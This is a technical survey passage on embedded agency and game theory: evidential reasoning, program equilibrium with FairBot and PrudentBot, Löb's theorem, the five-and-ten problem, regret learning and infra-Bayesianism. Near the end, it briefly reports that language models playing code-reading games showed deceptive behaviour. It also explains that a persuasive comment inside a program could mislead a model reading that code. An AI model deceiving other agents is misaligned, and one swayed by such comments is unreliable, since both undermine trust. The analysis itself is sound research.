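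For the twins, I find the evidential argument more convincing, but it depends on the agent being right about why its actions are correlated with the other's. Meulemans and colleagues also choose evidential decision theory because current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. That is a reason of convenience, and relying on conditional probabilities can lead to a known failure. In *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues describe how a sequence model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about hidden facts.

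Suppose a model learns from the records of doctors who treat two infections, A and B, with drugs A and B respectively. The doctors run a test that the records leave out, and they choose the right drug 99% of the time. The right drug works in 90% of attempts and the wrong one in 10%. The model now has to treat a patient without the test. It assigns equal probability to both infections and happens to choose drug A. In the records, patients given drug A usually had infection A, so the model raises its probability that this patient has infection A to 99%.

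If the drug fails, the odds in favour of infection A fall by a factor of 9, but when the model gives drug A again, those odds rise by a factor of 99. The model therefore becomes more confident that drug A is right each time the drug fails and it gives it again. If the model treated its choices as interventions, the first failure would leave odds of 9 to 1 in favour of infection B, and the model would change drugs. Ortega and colleagues recommend this solution.

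An embedded Bayesian agent can also escape the delusion by learning that it is not one of the doctors. Suppose it gives a prior probability of one in a million to a universe in which the patient has infection B and the agent gives drug A without knowing which infection it is. Each failure is about nine times as likely in that universe as in one where an informed doctor is treating infection A. After six failures, the first universe is the more likely of the two. A prior that contains a grain of truth about the agent itself therefore eventually corrects the delusion, but the correction may come too late to help the patient.

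The doctors' choices were correlated with the infection because the doctors had seen the test. That correlation disappears once the model makes the choices. The twins' choices stay correlated however long either deliberates, because both are running the same deliberation. An agent that can tell these cases apart will treat the patient correctly under either theory, but the theories will still differ on the twins.

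### Actions that the agent is sure not to take

Suppose twin agents are both certain that they will cooperate. To check that cooperating is best, each agent has to know what its twin would do if the agent itself defected. But each agent gives its own defection a probability of zero, so calculating the probability of its twin's action given that defection would require dividing by zero.

Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives every finite history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. But as the agent learns to predict itself, the probability of some actions may still approach zero. To describe the end point, they take the limit of the forecasts' predictions about each action, over a sequence of forecasts that all contain some uncertainty.

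The answer depends on the sequence. In this example, ε is a small probability that shrinks to zero:

| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only the agent defects | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 1 − ε | ε | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast 2 | 1 − ε | 0 | ε | 3 |

Both forecasts approach certainty that the players will cooperate, but the agent should cooperate under Forecast 1 and defect under Forecast 2. As long as it cooperates, it can't learn from its observations which forecast is correct, so its estimate of how well defecting would turn out depends on how its prior distributed the last one-in-a-million share of probability.

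Wyeth raises the same problem for an agent that reads its own source code and so becomes nearly certain of its decisions. With a universal prior it never actually divides by zero, but he leaves open what happens as the probabilities of some actions get very close to it. (Agents that prove theorems about their own code have a related difficulty, called the five-and-ten problem.)

### Embedded equilibria

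In a Nash equilibrium, each player evaluates the actions it doesn't take by assuming that the others' policies stay fixed. Meulemans and colleagues replace this assumption in two ways, building on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's work on "dependency equilibria".

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is an embedded best response to that player's own forecast, and each forecast matches what happens in play. The players may believe anything about actions that never occur. In an embedded equilibrium, they also have to agree about those actions. The players share a list of possible universes, with a probability for each, that describes how their policies might depend on one another. When a player considers an action it never takes, it uses this list to work out what the others would do.

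| | What a player assumes if it considers an untaken action | Can both players cooperate in one round of the prisoner's dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | The others' policies stay the same | No |
| Embedded equilibrium | The others' policies may change, in a way that all players agree on | Yes, if the common list says that they act alike |
| Subjective embedded equilibrium | Whatever the player itself believes | Yes, if each believes that they act alike |

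Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, with a common list in which the others' policies never change. Every embedded equilibrium is a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium can produce. Kalai and Lehrer showed that when ordinary Bayesian players play a repeated game, every subjective equilibrium produces the same observable play as some Nash equilibrium, so this difference doesn't arise.

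The main convergence theorem concerns repeated games in which the players see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. It assumes that each player follows an embedded best response, and that its forecast ρ has a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. A grain of truth now means that ρ gives positive weight to the real universe, including the player itself. Under these assumptions, for any ε above 0 there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the rest of the game is an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. The ε limits the error in the players' forecasts, and their policies are still exact best responses to those forecasts. If all the players also have the same ρ, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

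Twins with a low α defect forever, and this is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. Where players don't know the rules or see only part of what happens, Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to a similar equilibrium that allows for private information. But they also prove that in this setting any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, because each player may believe that doing anything else would be disastrous. The general theorem therefore guarantees that players will predict what happens, but guarantees almost nothing about how well they will do. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that more active exploration, such as Thompson sampling, could help, but they leave adapting it to these agents for future work.

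### A predictor that forecasts its own users

These theorems assume a grain of truth, which is harder to provide when the real universe contains the agent's own reasoning. One of the paper's solutions extends the reflective-oracle construction from environments to universes. The other is a new device, the reflective universal inductor.

The inductor is a weighted average of programs, each of which writes out a universe's actions and percepts bit by bit. These programs can use an oracle to check whether, after a given history, the inductor gives a probability above p that the next bit will be 1 (or 0). So a program can contain agents that use the inductor to predict each other, and the inductor's forecasts already take those agents into account. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a self-consistent inductor exists for every prior of the kind they consider, though they don't know whether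 there is only one.

Like classical theories of universal prediction, and unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor leaves out the probability lost to programs that never halt. In return, before producing each bit, a program must set a limit on its queries to the inductor, without consulting it, and then stay within that limit.

An agent cannot compare the exact values of two actions, or plan over an infinite future, with any fixed number of queries. The agents in this construction therefore plan a limited number of steps ahead and accept a small error. If they plan further ahead over time and the error shrinks to zero, they still converge to an approximate equilibrium.

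The inductor has one prior built into it, so every agent that uses it starts with the same beliefs, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Sharing a prior is reasonable for copies of one system, but much less so for strangers negotiating with each other. No program can compute the inductor, for the same reason that none can compute AIXI's forecasts.

Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in a neural network trained on records of agents that predict each other. The network produces a forecast directly, so it avoids an endless simulation. Explicit reasoning about what each agent expects of the others may correct some of its errors, although this adds computation but no new information. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the network's forecasts are consistent with the behaviour of agents that rely on them. If the records come from other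 agents, the network's forecasts of its own actions will at first describe those agents, as happened with the model that learned from doctors.

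## Agents represented as source code

The twins in the last section had to infer from experience that they were playing against a copy. If the players are computer programs, they could read each other's code instead. Source code is a complete functional model of an agent because it determines what the agent does in every situation, including those that have never come up. A player with the code doesn't need to learn this model from past games.

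In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns an action, possibly at random:

program : source code → Δ(A)

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could expect a higher payoff from submitting a different program. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, but the actions the programs return need not be an equilibrium of the original game. The term comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the main example in Tennenholtz's paper to earlier papers by Howard and McAfee.

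One example is a program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it earn 2 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

This argument doesn't need evidential decision theory, because a player in a program game who submits a different program changes the other program's input and so causes it to defect. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent's choice is only evidence of what its twin will do.

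This approach works only if the two texts match exactly. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that if someone adds even a comment to one copy, the original will defect against it. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into hostile cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to do all the reasoning about which programs to trust.

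Looser checks of a program's text are easy to fool. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who has written several papers on program games, described an early tournament in which some entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Programs that simulate each other

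A program could choose its move based on what its opponent's code does, regardless of how that code is written. The obvious way is to run the opponent's program with its own code as the input, then copy the move that the opponent makes. This works if one player submits such a program first and the other then replies, because the best reply is to cooperate. But if both players submit one, neither program ever halts, because each run starts another and has to wait for it to finish.

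One could look for pairs of actions that are consistent with both programs instead of simulating them. For two programs that copy each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent. In matching pennies, if the matcher's program copies its opponent and the mismatcher's does the opposite, no pair of definite actions is consistent. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program Equilibrium*, give a condition under which exactly one outcome is consistent, but Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several or none.

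*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) changes the simulating program so that it cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain, and each run has a probability ε of ending it. If ε is 0.05, a chain contains 20 runs on average, and only about one in 170 contains more than 100. The innermost run cooperates and each run around it copies that action, so both programs are certain to cooperate.

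To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose that one player submits some other program, which cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs used so far, the other program's expected payoff is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

As long as ε is below 1/2, this increases with q. At ε = 0.05, a program that always defects gets 1.1 on average, and one that always cooperates gets 2.

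Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat. The innermost run corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and each outer run responds to the action of the run just inside it, as tit-for-tat responds to the previous round. He uses the same method to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single round. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that each run observes only the previous round, so the construction doesn't directly cover strategies that need a longer memory.

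The chain also resembles the finite-depth models, with outright cooperation as level 0. But its depth is random, so neither program has to model its opponent as simulating less deeply than it does. Random depth even helps in matching pennies. Suppose each program shows heads with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulates its opponent. The matcher's program then shows the same side as the simulated opponent, and the mismatcher's shows the opposite side. The matcher ends up showing heads about 53% of the time and the mismatcher about 50%, close to the equilibrium of 50% for both.

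Simulation doesn't require understanding the opponent's code, so it also works on programs that are hard to interpret. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, lists among the method's problems that it can take a long time to run. This problem is much worse with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every run starts two more with probability 0.95, and the process has only about a 5% chance of ever ending.

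### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid simulation with FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, two FairBots find proofs about each other and cooperate. They do so even though they seem to face the same circle as two simulators, because each needs a proof about the other, whose action depends on whether it finds a proof about the first.

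Take a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that is strong enough to describe programs and proofs. Write □P for "there is a proof of P in this system". Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

In other words, if the system can prove that P is true if it is provable, then it can prove P itself. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the system would accept □P → P for every statement P, including false ones, which they expect to have no proof. But the system can't prove □P → P for every P if it is consistent. If it proved this for a false statement such as 0 = 1, it would prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, and so that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

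The proof uses a self-referring sentence, S, which is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that S has a proof. Combined with S, this gives a proof of P. We assumed that if P has a proof, then P is true, so we have shown that if S has a proof, then P. This is equivalent to S, so we have proved S. S therefore has a proof, and P follows.

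Suppose two programmers write FairBot in different languages. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the code, □A → B and □B → A, since each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will.
2. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, both programs cooperate, which means that □(A and B) → (A and B).
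4. The system can prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".

Each program's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. Löb's theorem guarantees that the proofs exist, so a complete search will find them. This rules out mutual defection, which looks consistent at first because both programs would defect if neither found a proof.

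A search through all possible proofs never ends if no proof exists, so a usable FairBot has to stop at some maximum proof length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with such a limit. The programs may have different limits, as long as both are high enough. Limiting the search makes the result computable, but it can still take a lot of computation. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, a naive search would have to check about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters.

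Programs that use the two remedies also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). FairBot's opponent here is the program that cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates FairBot and copies its move. If FairBot finds a proof that this program will cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and so the other program does too. A proof that the other program cooperates would therefore guarantee that it does, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

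### Checking how the opponent treats others

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 when it could have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what each program earns, with ε = 0.05. A "rewritten copy" behaves the same way as the original but has different source code.

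| | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects | Against a rewritten copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulation with ε | 2 | 0.95 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs a stronger system for the second proof. FairBot defects against a defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that FairBot will defect requires proving that no such proof exists, and the original system can't do this without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the system's consistency as an axiom. If it used the original system for both proofs, it could no longer cooperate with itself.

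PrudentBot also has to consider how its opponent acts towards a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that this is necessary for "modal agents", which base their actions only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. A modal agent that considers only how its opponent acts towards it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator, because it can prove the same thing about both. To tell them apart, it has to consider what they would do in a game with another agent. Kenton and colleagues' test for agency also depends on what a system would do in other circumstances.

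Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. The virus is technically cooperating, but people feel no obligation to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. The example works because the host doesn't care about the virus. The paper acknowledges that if the unconditional cooperator were a person whose welfare mattered to the other player, the payoffs would change and the game might no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

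Even PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues hope to exclude such opponents as unnatural, but they have no formal criterion for doing so.

### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to make an obvious mistake. Suppose an agent wants as much money as possible and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. In a version that Demski and Garrabrant describe, two programs can each refer to the other's code. The world program, U, runs the agent program, A, and returns 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten.

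The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A takes the five, U returns x, and if A takes the ten, U returns y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This seems safe because it seems no such proof could exist.

Let P be the statement "if A takes the five, U returns 5, and if A takes the ten, U returns 0". Suppose P has a proof short enough for the agent to find. The agent then takes the five and U returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P has such a proof, P is true. The system can prove this from the two programs, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds this proof and takes the five.

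The agent has proved P, which is true in a world where the agent takes the five, but P is useless for working out what the agent would have got from the ten. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the extra time is what allows the agent to find the proof.

This design takes the ten by default and the five only if it finds a proof. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for proofs of what both actions lead to, shortest first, and acts on the first one it finds. In this simple world it takes the ten. But if someone replaces U with a more complicated program that does the same thing, the proof of the true outcomes gets longer while the misleading proof stays short, and the agent may find the misleading one first.

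An agent that is somewhat uncertain about its own action can't prove what it will do, but it might still have unreasonable expectations about what its actions would lead to. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent always takes the left path because it believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case other things would go wrong too. The agents in the last section had a similar problem with actions they gave almost no probability.

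Occasional random exploration gives an agent real evidence about each action, but the result of a random action sometimes differs from the result of adopting that action as a policy. Suppose an agent that explores at random applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A random theft may succeed, because the interviewer could not have predicted it. If the agent concludes that stealing is a good policy and adopts it, the interviewer will see this in the code and reject the agent.

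To choose between the bills, an agent needs to know the payoff as a function of its action. But U takes no input, so this agent, like Emmy, has no such function. A programmer looking at U from outside can replace A with another agent and see what U returns. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this already divides the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it, and that most of the difficulty lies in making that division. In a program game, the players who choose the programs are in the programmer's position, and the rules of the game provide the hole. An agent that finds its own code inside U has to decide for itself what else it could have done, because the code doesn't determine the alternatives.

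Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody can yet formally describe something people do when they choose between options. This seems right, since the agent fails even though it knows everything about its world. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect future machines to keep taking the smaller bill.

### Small changes and many equilibria

Whether programs cooperate by proof depends on details that look harmless. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report counterintuitive outcomes between players that can fully inspect each other. One example is a program that reverses FairBot's rule and cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. A proof that both will defect would make each of them defect, so by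 Löb's theorem such a proof exists. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, the logic doesn't depend on which action is called "cooperate", so the two copies take whichever action they try to prove the other will take.

Another variant cooperates if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent will defect". This program cooperates with itself. It also cooperates with an opponent that always defects, because the statement is true of that opponent too, and it then earns nothing.

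Program games also have many equilibria. Suppose player 1 submits a program that cooperates 60% of the time if player 2 submits a specified program that always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. If player 2 submits the specified program, player 1 expects 2.4 and player 2 expects 1.2. This is player 2's best response, because any other program would earn it at most 1. Player 1 could lower its rate of cooperation to 50%, at which point player 2 would earn no more by accepting than by refusing. In general, programs that compare texts can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others punish it. If each player commits to a program that favours itself and punishes everything else, they end up punishing each other. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in other games their methods leave the players with a bargaining problem, and they don't offer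 a solution. Players with reflective oracles had a similar difficulty, because they needed to share an oracle.

The most basic objection is that agents can rarely read each other's code. Trading programs play against each other all the time, but Oesterheld points out that their owners have good reason to keep them secret, since one firm's gain is usually another's loss. Auctioneers publish their rules, but bidders don't have to. He finds a closer match in institutions that can read each other's laws and constitutions, the example that motivated Critch, Dennis and Russell. But a constitution specifies behaviour much less completely than a program does. A player also needs assurance that the other side is running the code it published.

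Filan suggests treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs that agents might have about each other, and Oesterheld agrees. This interpretation makes the model more widely relevant but weakens the argument, because Löb's theorem is about proofs, and neither of them claims to know whether anything like it holds for merely well-founded beliefs.

### Language models that read and write policies

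One neural network can't easily take another as input, even when it has access to the other's parameters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) gives two reasons. A network that reads another network's parameters must be large, and if the other network has to read it in turn, that second network must be larger still. The parameters are also a poor description of behaviour, since reordering a network's hidden units changes the parameters but not what the network does. Lin and colleagues therefore write policies as short Python programs and have a language model read them.

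The method updates two players' programs in turn. While one player's program stays fixed, o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, reads it and writes a program for the other player in response. The method tests the new program for errors and runs it against the fixed one in several games. The model uses written feedback on the tests and games to revise the new program, and then the players swap roles. At the end, the method keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined reward.

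The programs played three small games in which each player has three actions and both get the same payoff. In the hardest, the "climbing game", the players earn 11 each if both choose the first action, but lose 30 each if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs reached the best combined payoff of 22 almost immediately in this game, and they also found the best outcomes in the other two.

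In the fourth task, which was harder, two players move around a five-by-five grid and have to pick up each item of food together, as quickly as possible. Some episodes came close to the best score of about 0.554, but the average score fluctuated and fell towards the end. The method returned the programs from the 16th step, which had done best. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not yet stable.

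The paper presents the method as a practical form of program equilibrium, but the experiments don't test its main promise. No player has a reason to betray the other in any of the tasks. The model reads the opponent's code only while it writes a reply, and the finished program doesn't take it as input. In the climbing game, both published programs always choose the first action, which is already a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to any program that doesn't read its opponent's code is to defect, so the same procedure should end in mutual defection.

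Lin and colleagues describe Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) as the first work to use language models as approximate readers of code in program games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner prompted models to play games in which the agents could see each other's code and, according to Lin and colleagues, found both cooperative and deceptive behaviour.

A language model can be misled by comments in another agent's source code. One of the programs for the climbing game contains the comment "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." Comments have no effect on what a program does, so simulating the program or proving theorems about its behaviour would ignore this one. A language model reads it along with the code and may predict cooperation because of it. FairBot is safe from exploitation only because its proof system never proves anything false, and a language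 model's reading of a program isn't guaranteed to be correct.

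## Acting well without a correct model of the other agent

Reflective oracles and readable source code give an agent a correct model of its opponent, or at least a correct hypothesis that it can learn. Most agents have neither an oracle nor their opponent's source code. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all false may still predict fairly well but act very badly.

### When every hypothesis is false

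Kalai and Lehrer's theorem relies on a limit on forecasting errors, and a similar limit holds even when every hypothesis is false. If a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the Bayesian's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), where w is the hypothesis's prior weight. Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts, whom the Bayesian trusts more whenever they predict better than it does. This bound means that AIXI predicts about as well as any computable predictor, even in a world that no program can compute.

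This guarantee is only relative. For example, suppose the matcher considers two coins, "heads 70% of the time" and "heads 30% of the time", gives them equal prior weights, and shows heads when he is indifferent. The mismatcher alternates, starting with tails.

| Round | His probability for heads | He shows | She shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | 42% | Tails | Heads |
| 3 | 50% | Heads | Tails |
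| 4 | 42% | Tails | Heads |

Each tails moves his odds to 7 to 3 in favour of the second coin, and each heads moves them back to even. His beliefs oscillate forever, and he loses every round. But his forecasts are as good as either coin's. Over each pair of rounds, he gives her moves a probability of 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21, the same as under either coin (0.3 × 0.7).

His forecasts are also badly calibrated, since heads comes up every time he gives it a 42% chance. Demski and Garrabrant list oscillation and poor calibration among the possible effects of lacking the true hypothesis, along with bad estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure. They add that all existing optimality results for AIXI's actions, unlike those for its predictions, assume that the true environment is in its hypothesis class.

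### Learning from regret

The matcher could have won half the rounds by always showing heads. Regret measures this shortfall. A player's regret for an action is what he would have earned by taking it every round, against the moves his opponent actually made, minus what he did earn. After T rounds, the matcher's regret is about T/2 for both heads and tails. A no-regret learner's average regret per round approaches zero or falls below it, whatever the opponent does. The learner needs no hypotheses about the opponent, so it doesn't need a grain of truth.

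Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed a method called regret matching. In its simplest form, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret so far, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, he can choose in any way, such as by tossing a fair coin. Here is how the matcher might do against the same alternating opponent:

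| Round | Regret for heads | Regret for tails | Chance of showing heads | He shows | She shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Tails | Heads |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Tails | Tails |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Tails | Heads |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Heads | Tails |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | | |

To see why this works, let his regrets be x for heads and y for tails, both positive, and suppose she shows heads. With probability y/(x + y) he shows tails and loses, and x rises by 1. With probability x/(x + y) he shows heads and wins, and y falls by 1. The expected change in x² + y² is

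[y · (2x + 1) + x · (−2y + 1)] / (x + y) = 1

The terms in xy cancel because he chose his probabilities in proportion to his regrets. They also cancel if she shows tails, and the change is no larger when a regret is zero or negative. After T rounds the expected sum of squares is therefore at most T, so his expected regret is at most √T. Over 10,000 rounds, that bound is 100, or 0.01 a round.

Either always choosing heads or always choosing tails would win at least half the rounds, so the player can expect at least 0.49 a round against any opponent who can't foresee his random choices. Against a coin that shows heads 70% of the time, he can expect at least 0.69. Against an opponent who alternates between heads and tails, the guarantee is only about 0.5, although anyone who noticed the pattern could win every round, because regret compares him only with players who never change their action.

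### Correlated equilibrium

If all the players learn in this way, their behaviour has a regular structure in the long run. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know, and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player expects to gain by disobeying while the other obeys. For two drivers who want to keep to the same side of the road, one example is "both left" half the time and "both right" the rest of the time. A driver who hears "left" knows that the other has heard it too. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws the players' actions independently.

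Regret is connected to correlated equilibrium if we treat the record of past play as the mediator's distribution. If the matcher has no regret about the rounds in which he showed heads, he would not have gained by disobeying the instruction "heads". With two actions, the regret defined above already measures this. With more actions, a player has to keep a separate regret for each switch, such as "every time I chose A, I should have chosen B". Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if all players use a version of regret matching based on these switches, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

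Foster and Vohra (1997) had already reached the same set by a different method in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*. Their players best-respond to calibrated forecasts, meaning that when the forecast for an event is 42%, the event happens about 42% of the time. The forecasts of the matcher with two coins were not calibrated in this sense.

These results concern long-run frequencies and don't imply that the players learn to predict each other's next move, which Foster and Young showed to be impossible in some games. If the set contains more than one distribution, the frequencies may also keep moving within it.

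### Opponents who would have reacted

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against either move, so each time a player cooperates, its regret for not defecting rises by 1. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must therefore approach zero, whoever it plays against.

This is a mistake against an opponent with a grim trigger, who cooperates until the other player first defects. Over 100 rounds, two simple policies do as follows:

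| | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Always defect | 102 | 0 | 98 |

Ordinary regret holds the opponent's 100 acts of cooperation fixed, so by this measure the cooperator could have earned 300 by always defecting, 100 more than he did. But the opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first defection, so he could never have earned 300. The defector did much worse but has no regret, because the opponent defected against him almost every time.

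Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret as a remedy in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. It compares the learner's payoff with what the learner would have earned by playing a single action from the start, given how the opponent would have responded. By this measure, the defector's regret is 98 and the cooperator's is zero.

No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose a second opponent cooperates in the first round, then cooperates forever if the player defected in that round and defects forever if the player cooperated. A player who always defects earns 3 a round against this opponent, while one who starts by cooperating earns at most 1 a round from then on. The learner needs to defect first against this opponent and cooperate first against the grim trigger, but it has to choose its first move before it has any evidence of which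 one it faces.

Arora and colleagues therefore also consider opponents with a limited memory. If the opponent reacts only to the last few rounds, a learner can repeat each action in a long block and see what it earns once the opponent has adjusted. Against tit-for-tat, a block of cooperation earns about 2 a round and a block of defection about 1, so the learner comes to cooperate. However, the learner's own behaviour depends on its whole history, so its guarantees don't cover play against another learner of the same kind.

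### Hypotheses that leave something open

Regret minimisers use no hypotheses about the opponent. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism does use them, but each one can describe only part of the opponent's behaviour.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which must be closed and convex (it contains its boundary and every average of its members). The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of this set. Economists call such uncertainty Knightian. Instead, the agent values a policy by its expected reward under the least favourable member. If Ψ is the set and f is the reward that results from the policy, the value is

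E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

The agent chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

Suppose the matcher's hypothesis is "in every even-numbered round, she shows the opposite of what she showed in the round before". If this is true, he wins every even-numbered round. The hypothesis gives no information about the odd-numbered rounds, so in those he tosses a coin and expects 0.5 whatever she does. His guaranteed average is 0.75 a round, however thoroughly she models him, as long as she can't foresee his coin tosses. The hypothesis is true of the alternating opponent who beat the Bayesian in every round, and of a player who chooses her odd-numbered moves with a program far too complicated for him to run. To meet the grain-of-truth condition, a Bayesian would need a hypothesis that gave the right probabilities for those odd-numbered moves as well.

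*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that works among people. It can describe its own movements and the objects around it with ordinary probabilities, but it has only a set of possible distributions for what the people will do. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent also needs something like this to reason about itself, because it can't have a perfect model of itself.

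### Learning which partial hypothesis is true

The agent usually has to learn which of its hypotheses is true. If V is the highest value that any policy can guarantee under the true hypothesis, Appel and Kosoy define regret over T rounds as

T · V − expected total reward

using the worst environment that satisfies the hypothesis. The environment may change its behaviour from round to round and react to the agent's past actions, as long as it stays within the set. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret then does about as well as the best of their guarantees. For the matcher, "she may do anything" is always true but guarantees only 0.5, so he benefits from also considering the hypothesis worth 0.75.

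A "round" here can be a whole episode with many moves, in which case an action is a policy for the episode. A hypothesis can then describe how the opponent reacts within an episode. Appel and Kosoy don't compare the learner with the best policy in hindsight, because earlier work had found a family of episodic problems in which regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

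Appel and Kosoy's main result is a test of which hypothesis classes allow regret over T episodes to grow no faster than some power of T below 1. In one application, equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent chooses what happens after each move from a set that the agent has to learn. The agent's regret grows roughly as √T, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work. Over a million episodes these rates differ by a factor of ten, although the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. Appel and Kosoy don't provide an efficient way to compute the agent's choices.

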